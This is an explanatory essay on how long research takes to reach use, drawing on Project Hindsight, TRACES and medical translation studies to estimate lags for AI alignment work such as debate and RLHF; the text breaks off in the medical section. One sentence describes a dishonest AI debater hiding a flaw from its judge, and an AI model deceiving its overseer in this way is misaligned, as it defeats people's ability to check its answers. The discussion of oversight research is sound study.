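# How long research takes to reach use in other sciences, and what that implies for AI alignment

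## What a research lag is, and why alignment researchers ask about it

A research lag is the time between a stated start point in research, such as the publication of a discovery, and a stated end point in use, such as the sale of the first product that depends on it. Economists, historians and medical researchers have measured lags since at least the 1960s, mostly to find out whether and how soon spending on science produces weapons, medicines or higher output. People who work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, have a more urgent reason to ask about lags, because they want to know which alignment research can still matter if very capable AI arrives within a few years.

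Some forecasters think there is very little time. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

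Other experts expect a much longer wait. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work for at most five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the survey's panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050. Such dates may be somewhat late, because Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that experts had expected it to be slower. But 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five groups of forecasters, rated none of the forecasts as especially reliable. Anyone choosing a research project therefore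 has to allow for a wait of anywhere from a few years to a few decades.

People disagree about how much a few extra years would help. Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong. Responding to a later essay by Amodei, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on the research. Both claims could be true, since a large reduction can still leave considerable risk. But they disagree partly about research lags, because Amodei's hope requires a good deal of alignment work to go from idea to working practice within two years.

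### What alignment research is

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recounts that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960, before alignment was a research field, that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes alignment as "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". Alignment research works towards that goal and towards keeping AI systems from pursuing harmful aims. Its best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer.

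RLHF depends on people being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which gets harder as models get better. Researchers call the problem of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system scalable oversight. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as one solution. An AI model answers a question, two AI debaters take turns making arguments, and a human judge decides whether the transcript establishes that the answer is correct.

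Much of the research on debate is theoretical. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives the basic guarantee that, in the idealised game, the side proposing an answer has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is correct. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the size of the question (no faster than some fixed power of it), the judge can check answers to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class is thought to extend far beyond what the judge could check alone. Other work changes the rules of the game. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) presents a version that avoids the problem of "obfuscated arguments", where a dishonest debater hides a flaw so well that an honest opponent cannot point to it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a version whose guarantees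 hold in the worst case, not just on average.

Other researchers have tested debate with both people and language models as judges. They usually compare it with "consultancy", in which one model argues for one answer, and the experimenters assign it the wrong answer half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarizes these experiments and reports that judges were less accurate under consultancy than under debate. When the consultant was human, many of the judges' errors came from the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

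A payoff is the point at which a research result changes how someone builds, trains or runs a real system. RLHF has reached that point. The prover-estimator version of debate had not reached it when it was published, seven years after debate was first proposed. Its inventors' central empirical question was how to apply its recommendations in practical training experiments with language models.

### Choosing the start and the end

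A research lag of "seven years" is meaningful only if its start and end are defined. The count could start with the idea, its publication, or the first working demonstration. It could end with the first use anywhere, routine use, or the date by which half of all potential users have adopted the result.

In medicine, the measured length of a research lag depends heavily on where the measurement starts and ends. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on lags in health research and found that few were comparable, because they measured different stretches of the process. One entry in its table gives a lag of 306 years from publication to clinical advance for the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity used to diagnose heart disease.

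A count that long has to begin in the seventeenth century or earlier, with work on electricity or anatomy by people who weren't thinking of recording a heartbeat. The first demonstration came in 1887, when Augustus Waller recorded a human ECG in London. By 1903 Willem Einthoven had published recordings from an instrument accurate enough for clinical work, so counting from Waller gives a lag of 16 years. If the end point is the twelve-lead recording that hospitals still use, which Emanuel Goldberger completed in 1942, the lag from Waller is 55 years. All three figures are calculated correctly, but they differ because they measure the time between different events.

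The choice of endpoint also changes the lag measured across a whole dataset. Despina Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues traced medical interventions with very highly cited papers back to the first description of each. In the table that Morris and colleagues compiled, first human use came 0 to 28 years after that description, and the highly cited paper came 14 to 44 years after it, with a median of 24.

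The choice of end point has practical consequences for alignment. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a hope that once a company publishes a safety technique, its competitors can adopt it. They can, but they may be slow to do so. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* says that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and calls for closing the gap between the state of the art and the state of practice. If one careless developer is enough to cause a disaster, the lag that matters ends only when every frontier developer uses the technique, which could be much later than its first use at a careful company.

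### The chance of use before a deadline

In most fields a late result is still worth having. Morris and colleagues cite an estimate that British research on cardiovascular disease returned 9% a year in health gains, assuming a 17-year lag. The estimated return rises to 13% with a 10-year lag and falls to 6% with a 25-year lag.

Alignment researchers often reason as if they face a deadline, a date after which a result can no longer help because the systems it was meant for already exist and have done their good or harm. Write T for the number of years until that date. What a researcher wants to know is the chance that a result reaches use within T years:

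**chance of use within T years = p × G(T)**

Here p is the share of results that ever reach use. G(T) is the fraction of those results that reach use within T years, so it describes the lag among successes only (the conditional lag).

If 30 of 100 research results eventually reach use, p is 0.3. If 6 of those 30 arrive within 5 years, 15 within 15 years and 24 within 30 years, then G(5) is 6/30, or 0.2, G(15) is 0.5 and G(30) is 0.8. With a deadline five years away, the chance that a given result reaches use in time is 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. The chance is 15% with 15 years and 24% with 30 years, and it can never exceed 30% because the other 70 results never reach use.

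The median lag in this example is 15 years, but only 15% of results reach use within that time. The median alone might suggest 50%, because it leaves out the 70 results that never reached use. Such results are common in real data. For one group of Australian hospital studies, those with negative or inconclusive findings, a table in Morris and colleagues' review gives infinity as the upper end of the lag from ethical approval to publication, because some of the studies were never published. An infinite lag can't be included in an average, so the figures people quote tend to omit it.

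A median also fixes the curve at only one point. If p is 0.3, the median is 15 years, and every success takes between 12 and 18 years, the chance of use within five years is zero. If instead 12 of every 30 successes come in the first five years and only three more in the next ten, the median is still 15 years, but the chance of use within five years is 12%. Two fields with the same p and the same median can therefore be very different for someone with a short deadline.

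Forecasts of AGI have the same two-part form. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute survey gave an 80% chance that AGI comes before 2100 by the panel's reckoning and, if it does, a 25% chance that it comes by 2039. Multiplying gives about 20% by 2039. By 2050, the year that headlines would pick out, the figure is about 40%. (This is rough, since it multiplies medians taken across a panel.)

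T and G in the formula have to start from the same point. If G counts from publication and a project needs two years to produce anything publishable, a five-year deadline leaves three years, so the value to use is G(3). Since nobody knows T, one also has to average over its possible values. If the deadline is equally likely to be 5 or 30 years off, the example above gives a chance of (6% + 24%)/2, or 15%, and four fifths of that comes from the case where AI arrives late. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about strategy in general, that approaches that take a long time to pay off are worth most if AI arrives late, and plans that rely on existing techniques are worth most if it arrives early.

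*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a forum post from April 2025, disputes that a short deadline counts so heavily against slow research. It argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research agenda can guide the AI systems that take over alignment work later. On this view, the lag ends once human researchers have taken the work far enough for an AI to continue it. One reply, which like the post offered no data, estimated that short timelines make such research less useful by a factor of about 10, and objected that deep theory takes time away from work on the safety of systems about to exist.

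*If no near-term alignment strategy, research should aim for the long-term* argues that if no approach can reduce the danger soon, a researcher loses nothing by choosing one that might work later, even when disaster will probably come first. The argument is valid, but it assumes that p × G(T) is close to zero for every near-term option, which is a strong claim about lags.

One way to test such claims is to look at what happened to research in other fields. A set of past cases used this way is called a reference class, and the estimate it gives, before considering evidence specific to the new case, is called a prior. If theoretical results in computer science followed the same pattern as the 100 in the example, the prior for a new debate protocol with a five-year deadline would be 6%. The estimate would then rise if we learned that a large AI company had begun training models with the protocol.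 A different reference class, such as new drugs or car safety devices, might give a very different prior.

The evidence comes from several kinds of study. Some researchers have traced finished weapons and medical treatments back to the science behind them, others have followed citations from patents to papers, and economists have estimated how long research spending takes to raise output. There are also histories of mathematics, industrial laboratories and safety engineering. Estimating p and G from this evidence requires accounting for failures and unfinished cases, and a prior for alignment depends on how far alignment resembles the fields studied.

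## The linear model of innovation and its critics

The linear model of innovation holds that new technology begins with basic research, goes through applied research and development, and ends in production and use. Basic research aims to understand something, with no particular application as its assigned goal. Applied research tries to solve a stated practical problem, and development turns the solution into a design that works reliably. If innovation happens in this order, a research lag is the time a result takes to pass through the stages. If it often happens in some other order, some lags have no clear start or end, and a few are negative.

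### Where the model came from

People usually credit the linear model to Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American military research in the Second World War. In *Science The Endless Frontier*, Bush (1945) told the president that scientists do basic research "without thought of practical ends" and that this research sets the pace of technological progress. He called the resulting knowledge "scientific capital", a fund that practical applications have to draw on.

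Bush's report says that some fraction of basic research is statistically certain to prove highly useful, but that nobody can predict the results of a particular investigation. In the formula p × G(T), this means that p is above zero for basic research as a whole, but it doesn't tell us how large p is or how long the successes take. Bush also didn't treat the lag as fixed. He credited government coordination with taking penicillin from the laboratory to mass production in a fraction of the time it would otherwise have needed.

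Godin (2006), in *The Linear Model of Innovation*, found that nobody had documented the linear model's source, and argued that three scientific communities built it in three steps. According to *The End of the Line*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the historian Ronald Kline found that leading engineering societies were already promoting the model in the 1920s and 1930s. Godin also credits W. Rupert Maclaurin, an MIT economist who analysed innovation as a series of stages in the 1940s and 1950s.

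Godin thinks statistics helped keep the model alive. An agency that reports its spending under "basic research", "applied research" and "development" has a reason to keep thinking in those stages. The habit persists even among people who reject the model. Kratsios (2026) declares that the linear model "no longer holds" in *Science*, a White House report on research policy, but the report also charts annual funding for basic research.

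### Why a single lag needs a line

Measuring the lag between research and its use requires identifying a start and an end, and assuming that the start led to the end. Project Hindsight and TRACES, which traced weapons and inventions back to research, had to make this assumption. So did Ahmadpoor and Jones, who used a network of citations between patents and papers.

The first difficulty in measuring how long research takes to reach use is choosing the end point. *An Overview of Innovation*, a 1986 chapter by the engineer Kline and the economic historian Rosenberg, called it a serious mistake to treat an innovation as entering the economy on a precise date. Most inventions start out crude. The Wright brothers' 1903 aeroplane, for example, was economically worthless. In petroleum refining, John Enos found that introducing four major new processes cut costs by an average of 1.5% a year, and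 that later improvements to the same processes cut them by considerably more. American power stations needed 7 pounds of coal to generate a kilowatt-hour in 1910 and less than 0.9 pounds in the 1960s, but few people could name any of the innovations responsible. Measuring only to first use leaves out most of this benefit, and no later date is obviously the right end point.

The start point is no easier to identify. Kline and Rosenberg thought it ludicrous to suppose that anyone could produce an important innovation using only science from the last two years. Designers use the whole stock of knowledge about nature, including mechanics and thermodynamics. An engineer might look up a century-old result in an afternoon, but a study that traces the design back to that result could record a lag of 100 years. The age of the knowledge in a product is therefore a poor guide to how long research started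 today would take to reach use.

Sometimes research is finished before anyone needs the result. Chemists had largely completed the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap, so synthetic rubber became economically important only when the Second World War cut off natural supplies. Most of that lag of about 25 years had nothing to do with how hard the science was. Alignment techniques could be delayed in the same way if developers ignore a workable method until an accident or a law makes them want it.

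### The chain-linked model

Kline and Rosenberg proposed replacing the linear model with a chain-linked model. Its central chain starts with a design prompted by a possible market, then runs through detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and marketing. Feedback runs back along the chain, so a failed test or a customer's complaint changes the next design. Boeing's 707 beat its rival, the Douglas DC-8, partly because Boeing quickly corrected its early misjudgements about the aircraft's size and range.

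Research lies alongside this chain, and designers turn to it at any stage when they get stuck. They start with what they already know, then ask colleagues, search the literature and consult experts. Only if all of that fails do they need new research. Kline and Rosenberg's example was a new fuel-mixing system for car engines, which M. R. Showalter had developed and patented before anyone had the science needed to optimise it. (American car companies were strongly resisting it anyway.)

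The model has two remaining links. First, new science occasionally makes a whole industry possible, as it did with lasers and semiconductors. Second, technology supplies science with questions and with instruments, such as Galileo's telescope and Pasteur's microscope. *More on the Linear Model of Science and Technology* (Klein, 2015) quotes the economic historian Joel Mokyr's summary of Rosenberg's view that technology gives pure research much of its agenda.

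The chain-linked model suggests that the length of a lag depends on whether the relevant science can make predictions, though it doesn't imply any typical lag. A skilled designer can use mechanics immediately, because it predicts how a new structure will behave. Where a science can only describe and classify, designers have to build something, test it, learn from the result and build again. In 1986, Kline and Rosenberg put jet-engine combustion, new alloys and new drugs in this second group, and noted that development in such fields was slow and expensive.

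They also gave a reason why innovators underestimate how long their work will take. Climbers often reach what looked like the top of a mountain and find more mountain behind it. In the same way, solving one problem reveals another, and nobody knows at the start how many there are.

### When practice comes before theory

Thomas Newcomen had a steam engine pumping water out of a mine in 1712. Sadi Carnot's analysis of how much work an engine can get from heat, which became the foundation of thermodynamics, appeared in 1824. The lag from theory to first use is therefore minus 112 years. Measuring from Carnot to some later, better engine would give a positive lag, but it would hide the fact that engineers had built and used steam engines without the theory for over a century. For this reason, Zachary Pirtle uses the steam engine as a counterexample to the linear model in *A better mythology for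 science?* (Engineering Outcomes).

Thermodynamics still mattered when it came, because it sets an absolute limit on the efficiency of any heat engine, and designers can use it to identify which improvements are impossible. The bicycle is a more extreme case. People had been building and improving bicycles for a century, but as of 1986 Kline and Rosenberg knew of no acceptable analysis of why one stays upright with a rider on it.

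Donald Stokes, a political scientist, objected to a different part of Bush's picture, the idea that research lies on a spectrum from basic to applied. Louis Pasteur founded much of microbiology while working on spoiled wine, diseased silkworms and rabies. Stokes, in *Completing the Bush Model*, pointed out that such work belongs at both ends of the spectrum at once, and replaced the spectrum with two separate questions:

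| | Not inspired by use | Inspired by use |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr's model of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| **Does not seek it** | Not empty, but Stokes left it unnamed | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison's electric lighting) |

Stokes set out the scheme at length in a 1997 book, *Pasteur's Quadrant*, named after the top right-hand cell. Irving Langmuir's research on the surfaces of electronic components made by General Electric is an example from industry. No scientist had seen such surfaces until the technology produced them. Langmuir won a Nobel Prize for working out their physics, and the same research led to patents that protected the company's market for years. Stokes described science and technology as "two loosely coupled trajectories", each of which can advance for long periods without the other.

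If this is right, lags should be shorter for research in Pasteur's Quadrant than for pure basic research like Bohr's, because the practical problem already exists and the people who have it are looking for an answer. With pure basic research, somebody has to notice a use later. The prediction is plausible, but it can fail when the problem is hard. Aircraft designers badly wanted a good theory of turbulence, for example, and in 1986 they still didn't have one.

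Pure applied research has the shortest path to use, but it can miss discoveries. Edison noticed an odd effect when he heated a filament in a vacuum, and he recorded it but did not pursue it. Stokes, drawing on a remark by Rosenberg, suggested that Edison might have shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the electron if he had investigated the effect.

### Whether anyone believed the linear model

In 1991 Rosenberg wrote that "everyone knows that the linear model of innovation is dead" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day*, 2022). The historian David Edgerton doubted that the model had ever existed. In a 2004 paper, which Pirtle summarises, he argued that Bush never explicitly set out such a sequence or called it a model. He accepted that Bush implied something looser, a reservoir of basic knowledge from which applications flow.

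Edgerton objected to the quality of the argument against the linear model but did not defend the model itself. Edgerton (2008) points out that industrial firms, not universities, began the scientific study of photography, metallurgy and semiconductors. In *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, Edgerton observed that no academic would advocate the linear model, yet standard histories of technology take it for granted, so scholars end up attacking one cliché with another.

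This seems a fair reading of Bush, but American officials did believe something very close to the linear model. President Truman wrote in a message to Congress (Truman Library, 1952) that all technological development depends on basic research. The second annual report of the National Science Foundation described a sequence of basic research, applied research and development, in which "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding" (quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*). The foundation's *Support of Basic Research in the Sciences* (1952) applied the idea to photosynthesis, stating that practical progress would have to wait for much more basic knowledge. As Stokes noted, the agency had an interest in this view because its job was to fund basic research. The model also did not govern American policy for long. CSPO's *Science*, a reply to Kratsios from a policy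 centre at Arizona State University, lists decades of programmes that tied research more closely to industry.

Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo (2010) defended the model. They distinguished it from the caricature that critics attack, and argued that a refined version could accept many of the criticisms. Such a version could, for example, allow feedback at every stage but keep the claim that some technologies are impossible until somebody makes a particular discovery. Kline and Rosenberg agree that this is true of lasers and semiconductors. For those technologies, it makes sense to ask how long the discovery took to reach use.

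Innovations that start from a discovery seem to be a minority. Kline and Rosenberg cite a tabulation of successful innovations in which almost three quarters began with a perceived market need and only a quarter with a technical opportunity. Lags measured from discoveries may therefore describe innovation in general rather badly but still be useful to someone about to start basic research.

Balconi and colleagues also argued that the linear model doesn't favour any particular policy without further assumptions. Bush used the importance of basic research to argue for funding it, but assuming a deadline can change that conclusion. If basic research must come first and takes 30 years, someone with five years left has a reason to fund something else.

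### Theory first or experiments first in alignment

In alignment, the linear model would start with a theory of agents, a general account of how goal-directed systems come to have goals and act on them. Researchers would use the theory to derive methods for training and checking AI models, and developers would then adopt those methods. In the rival models, researchers learn what needs explaining by working with real systems, and much of the theory comes afterwards.

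A good argument for starting with theory comes from Kline and Rosenberg, even though they criticised the linear model. Without a predictive science, engineers can only build, test and rebuild. They can tolerate this with boilers and jet engines because they can survive a failed test. If a very capable AI system could do irreversible harm the first time it failed, developers would need to predict its behaviour before running it, and a theory that could do this might be worth a long wait.

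The argument for starting with experiments is that AI models, like Langmuir's surfaces, have properties that nobody could study until someone built them. Nor could anyone study how people respond to the models. The experiments on consultancy, for example, revealed errors by human judges that a proof about an idealised judge would have missed. Developers also don't yet use some existing methods, as the Singapore Consensus noted, and designers in the chain-linked model try existing knowledge first.

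Much of the disagreement depends on whether lessons from today's models will apply to far more capable ones. Kline and Rosenberg wrote that when a science can't predict how a new design will perform, the best guide is usually whatever worked in old ones. This helps a boiler designer because the next boiler will resemble the last. If AI systems change gradually, alignment researchers can work the same way. If an important ability appears suddenly, old designs may be a poor guide just when mistakes are most harmful.

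Research on debate between AI models partly fits both the linear model and its critics' account. Its history so far looks linear, with proofs about idealised games coming before practical training methods. But it also belongs in Pasteur's Quadrant, because the practical problem of supervising stronger systems prompted it. Its slow progress suggests that a practical motive doesn't guarantee a short lag between research and use. Apparent solutions have also proved incomplete, since new rules that avoided obfuscated arguments still left open how to train models with them.

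The forum post suggests that AI systems could finish long-horizon research, but how quickly they could do so depends on the model of innovation. If the remaining stages are mostly reasoning, as they might be in a linear scheme, a fast AI could complete them quickly. If the work needs repeated tests on real systems, the AI would still have to wait for the results. The reply to the post, that deep theory takes time away from making the next systems safe, is most persuasive to someone who expects useful theory to come out of that safety work anyway.

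The choice of innovation model also affects which historical cases are suitable comparisons for alignment research. The closest cases to a general theory of agents are discoveries whose uses were found later, such as the laser. A change to how developers train their current AI models is more like an improvement to a refinery, for which the lag from basic research may not be the right thing to measure.

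## Tracing weapons and inventions back to their research

Between 1945 and 1963 the US Department of Defense spent about $10 billion on research in science and technology, and by the mid-1960s critics were asking what it had got for the money. Some suggested it could rely instead on research paid for by NASA and the National Science Foundation. The department responded by tracing the new technology in weapons it already had back to the people who thought of it. Colonel Raymond Isenson, who directed the work, described it in *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), a report from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering.

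### How the Hindsight teams worked

Teams of military and civilian specialists studied 20 weapons and pieces of equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a howitzer, a night-vision scope and the C-141 transport aircraft. Each team compared a system with its predecessor and listed the science and technology that the predecessor hadn't used. The team then asked the engineers who had used a new component where the idea came from, went to that person or document, and repeated the question until it reached the originator. Isenson chose to work backwards because researchers seldom know all the ways other people use their results.

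The teams counted "events", each a new idea together with the work that tested it, usually up to the first demonstration that it was feasible. One event was the development of a better steel for the howitzer. The teams documented 710 events and classed 91% as technology and 9% as science.

Isenson also divided basic research into directed and undirected research. In directed basic research, scientists start from a problem that somebody has stated and report back to that person. In undirected research, they start from a phenomenon that interests them and report to other scientists. Directed basic research is therefore close to what Stokes later called use-inspired basic research.

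### Nine years from research to design

For directed basic research, the median time from a scientific event to the use of its result in a weapon's design was nine years. Isenson's report adds that undirected research can take 20 years or more. The nine-year figure is based on about 60 events, because only 9% of the 710 were science. There is very little support for the 20-year figure, since Isenson classed 98% of the science events as mission-oriented, leaving one or two that weren't.

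The nine years end when the result enters a design, well before the equipment enters service. The C-141's first development contract dates from April 1961, and the aircraft entered service in October 1964, so counting to first service could add more than three years. In alignment, the equivalent end point would be a developer's decision to include a technique in its next training run. Debate between AI models was first proposed in 2018 and will be nine years old in 2027, but about half of the successful results in Hindsight's directed research took longer than nine years.

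Most of the events began with a practical problem. In 61% of them, researchers were trying to meet the requirements of a specific system, and in another 27%, a need shared by a whole class of weapons. Isenson concluded that a definite goal may well speed up the transfer of research into use. This fits Stokes's scheme, but the evidence is weak because Hindsight found almost no undirected research for comparison.

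In a sample of events, the median delay between having an idea and starting research on it was a few days, and the average was three to four weeks. Isenson presumed that when funding is slow, people move on to other ideas. If so, the data leave out ideas that had to wait for funding, because they never became events. The later work of taking a typical event from its first demonstration to readiness for use cost about 15 times as much as the event itself.

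Each improved weapon also depended on several results. The howitzer needed only five to seven, but going from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about 50, and the Navy's Mark 56 mine needed more than 100 to improve on its predecessor. A finished result could therefore go unused for years until the others were ready.

Engineers also did not reliably know what was missing. Before the development of the C-141 and of the Bullpup and Lance missiles, officials received mistaken assurances that the necessary knowledge was already available. About 41% of Lance's events and 60% of Minuteman II's happened after development had started. Across all the systems, two thirds of the events came before design began. Programmes that built prototypes first, such as those for the Mark 56 and Mark 57 mines, typically began full development with a third as many unsolved problems as the others.

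### The limits of the Hindsight evidence

The teams generally looked for technology from 1945 onwards, though they accepted some science from as early as 1935. This limited how long a lag they could find. Development of Bullpup began in 1954, for example, so research from 1945 or later could have been at most nine years old by then. The median lag of nine years is partly a result of this short window. Isenson acknowledged that Hindsight supports no valid conclusion about the long-term value of undirected research.

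The weapons relied heavily on older science. Fewer than 16% of the technology events drew on science from after 1935. The rest applied nineteenth-century theory, came from trial and error, or needed no scientific explanation. If the teams had counted every use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events.

The method could instead make the lags look too long. Isenson believed that more than 80% of the events had contributed to at least three applications besides the systems in the study. The system a team examined may not have been the first to use a result, so the time to first use could be shorter than nine years.

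The teams also accepted people's claims to have had an idea first, without requiring a patent or other document. Isenson thought this did little harm, since the project was mainly about the conditions in which good research happens. It matters more for measuring lags, because if somebody else had the idea five years earlier, the recorded lag is five years too short.

Each team had about three months per system, and Isenson estimated that a more thorough search would have found two to three times as many events as the 710 they identified. To see whether the missing events mattered, two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately. One investigated almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the events on the shorter list. The two lists gave nearly the same breakdown of costs and funding sources. This is reassuring about the sampling, but both teams followed the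 same rules, so comparing their lists can't reveal an error in those rules. The teams' choice of whom to ask could also have skewed the results. The Minuteman II team noted that companies were eager to document their contributions, while government laboratories often lacked the time, records or motive to do so.

Hindsight did not study failures, so it gives no estimate of p, the share of results that ever reach use. Isenson explained that failures were hard to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never entered service, yet it was one of the richest sources of technology, including inertial navigation and liquid-fuelled rocket engines, for the weapons that did. An experiment that disproves a hypothesis can also be useful.

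Isenson's cost figures don't solve this problem. He estimated that the research behind the 20 systems cost roughly $600 million, or 6% of what the department had spent on research since 1945. But the other 94% includes research for every other weapon the department owned, so p could be far higher than 6%.

### TRACES and the Battelle follow-up

*Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968), commissioned by the National Science Foundation, follows five civilian innovations back to their origins, with no fixed cutoff date. They are the video tape recorder, the oral contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (ceramics used in electronic components) and matrix isolation, a technique in which chemists trap reactive molecules in a frozen, inert solid to study them.

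The researchers classed about 70% of the key events as non-mission research (which aims at knowledge for its own sake), 20% as mission-oriented research and 10% as development and application. Non-mission research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation appeared, and 75 to 80% of it was complete 15 to 20 years beforehand.

These figures measure the age of the knowledge in finished products, not the lag a scientist should expect before a new discovery is used. For instance, chemists may have used some of the chemistry behind the pill for something else decades earlier.

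In 1973 researchers at Battelle's Columbus Laboratories extended TRACES, again for the National Science Foundation. They measured the time from the first conception of an innovation to its first realisation. The mean across ten innovations was 19.2 years, with the video tape recorder taking 6 years and the heart pacemaker 32. The lags would be considerably longer if they were measured from the earlier science that TRACES recorded, most of which came before anyone had conceived of the innovation.

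### Why the studies disagree

Hindsight found one or two undirected science events among 710, while TRACES classed 70% of its events as non-mission research, and both counts could be accurate.

The cutoff date explains much of the difference. Multiplying the TRACES percentages suggests that more than half of the events in TRACES were non-mission research done at least 15 years before the innovation. For a weapon designed in 1960, such research would date from 1945 or earlier, and the Hindsight teams mostly excluded research that old.

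The choice of cases matters just as much. Hindsight compared improved weapons with older ones of the same kind and left out everything the older weapons already used. A better torpedo still depends on all the physics in the old one, but none of that physics counts as an event. Isenson expected that the first atomic bomb would instead show a few very important events due to Einstein, Fermi and a handful of other physicists. TRACES chose innovations that were new in kind. One of them, matrix isolation, is itself a tool for basic research, so we would expect to find basic research behind it.

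Counting events also gives a small improvement the same weight as a major discovery. Isenson defended this with the example of the transistor, which would have been of little use in a missile's guidance computer if capacitors had still been large and leaky. The example shows that both parts were necessary, but not that they were equally hard to discover or that their lags deserve equal weight in an average. Isenson accepted that equal weighting makes sense only within a single weapon.

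In all 20 systems, Isenson found only two cases in which recent science had given engineers a fundamentally different way to reach a goal: the thermal battery and solid-state devices such as the transistor. Weighting events by importance would therefore raise the share of science in Hindsight, though we can't say by how much without an agreed measure of importance.

The sponsors also had an interest in the results. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) describes the 1969 study as an apparent justification of how the Department of Defense did research, at a time when Congress was questioning it. The National Science Foundation had an equally clear interest in showing the value of undirected research. Either sponsor could favour the kind of research it paid for through the choice of cutoff and cases, without distorting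 any data.

The two studies apply to different kinds of new projects. Work on a problem that AI developers already have is closer to Hindsight's directed research, so nine years is a reasonable first guess at the median lag to a design decision, if the work succeeds. Work on a general theory of agents is closer to the non-mission research in TRACES, so 20 to 30 years is the more relevant figure, although it comes from only five innovations.

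### Project Hindsight Revisited

In 2004 the head of the US Army's science and technology programme asked for new studies modelled on Hindsight. Lyons and colleagues, at the National Defense University, studied the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles. Hindsight had used more than 100 people over four years, but the new project used three people over a year and a half.

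They identified 134 "critical technology events". This category was broader than Isenson's because it included management decisions, such as the choice of a gas turbine over a diesel engine for the Abrams, and ideas that never went into the finished weapon. Government laboratories produced about 40% of the events, industry about 28%, and the two working jointly about 20%. They roughly estimated that more than half of the technologies had not yet left the laboratory when work on them for these systems began.

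Lyons and colleagues agreed with most of the 1969 findings, including the importance of close contact between researchers and users, but disagreed about basic research. Isenson thought that recent science mostly helped by explaining things engineers were already using. Lyons and colleagues found that it directly supplied the foundations of the new systems, and that scientists had usually finished it well before the weapons programme started. If they are right, a lag measured from the start of the programme leaves out much of the time that matters to a basic researcher.

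Their own method has a similar gap. They noted that they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory in the early twentieth century, but chose not to because it would have revealed little about how the department develops weapons. Starting there would have made the lag for the sights well over half a century. They also studied only weapons that the Army had successfully fielded, so these studies can't provide the missing estimate of p either.

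### Inventions that could have come earlier

In 2026, Brian Potter, who writes the newsletter Construction Physics, used an AI model to estimate how much earlier people could have built each of 166 inventions, and found that the gap has narrowed since 1900. This gap covers only the time when an invention was already possible and nobody had made it, so it excludes the years spent waiting for necessary science or materials.

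If the narrowing is real, inventors now waste less time once the pieces are available, and waiting for those pieces takes up more of the lag. Looking harder for overlooked combinations of existing ideas would then be a less promising way to shorten lags.

The estimates depend on the judgement of a model that already has information about how each invention turned out, and an idea can seem easier to think of once somebody has had it. The list is also biased towards short gaps, particularly for recent decades, because it can't include an invention that has been possible since 1950 but that nobody has made yet.

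## The 17-year figure and other lag estimates in medicine

Doctors and research funders often say that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001), an American report on health care, put the delay at about 15 to 20 years, and WashU's *Closing the research-practice gap* (2026), a university news article, still gives 15 to 17. The 17-year figure covers only part of the path from laboratory to patient, and other researchers who arrived at 17 were timing different parts. These limits matter because the number is so widely known that it is an obvious candidate for a prior.

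### From laboratory to routine care

A new drug usually begins with discovery research, in which scientists study a disease and find a compound that might treat it. They test the compound in cells and animals, then in people. Phase I trials check safety and dose in a small group, phase II trials look for signs that the drug works, and phase III trials compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell it. Reviewers combine the trial results, a panel of experts writes a guideline recommending the drug, a health service or insurer agrees to pay for it, and doctors begin to prescribe it routinely.

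Medical researchers call the work up to the first human test "type 1 translation", and the work from human trials to ordinary care "type 2 translation". Type 1 is also called "bench to bedside", although it ends before treatments reach ordinary care. Morris and colleagues struggled to find measurements of type 1 lags, and only one of the 23 papers they reviewed followed research through to its use in practice.

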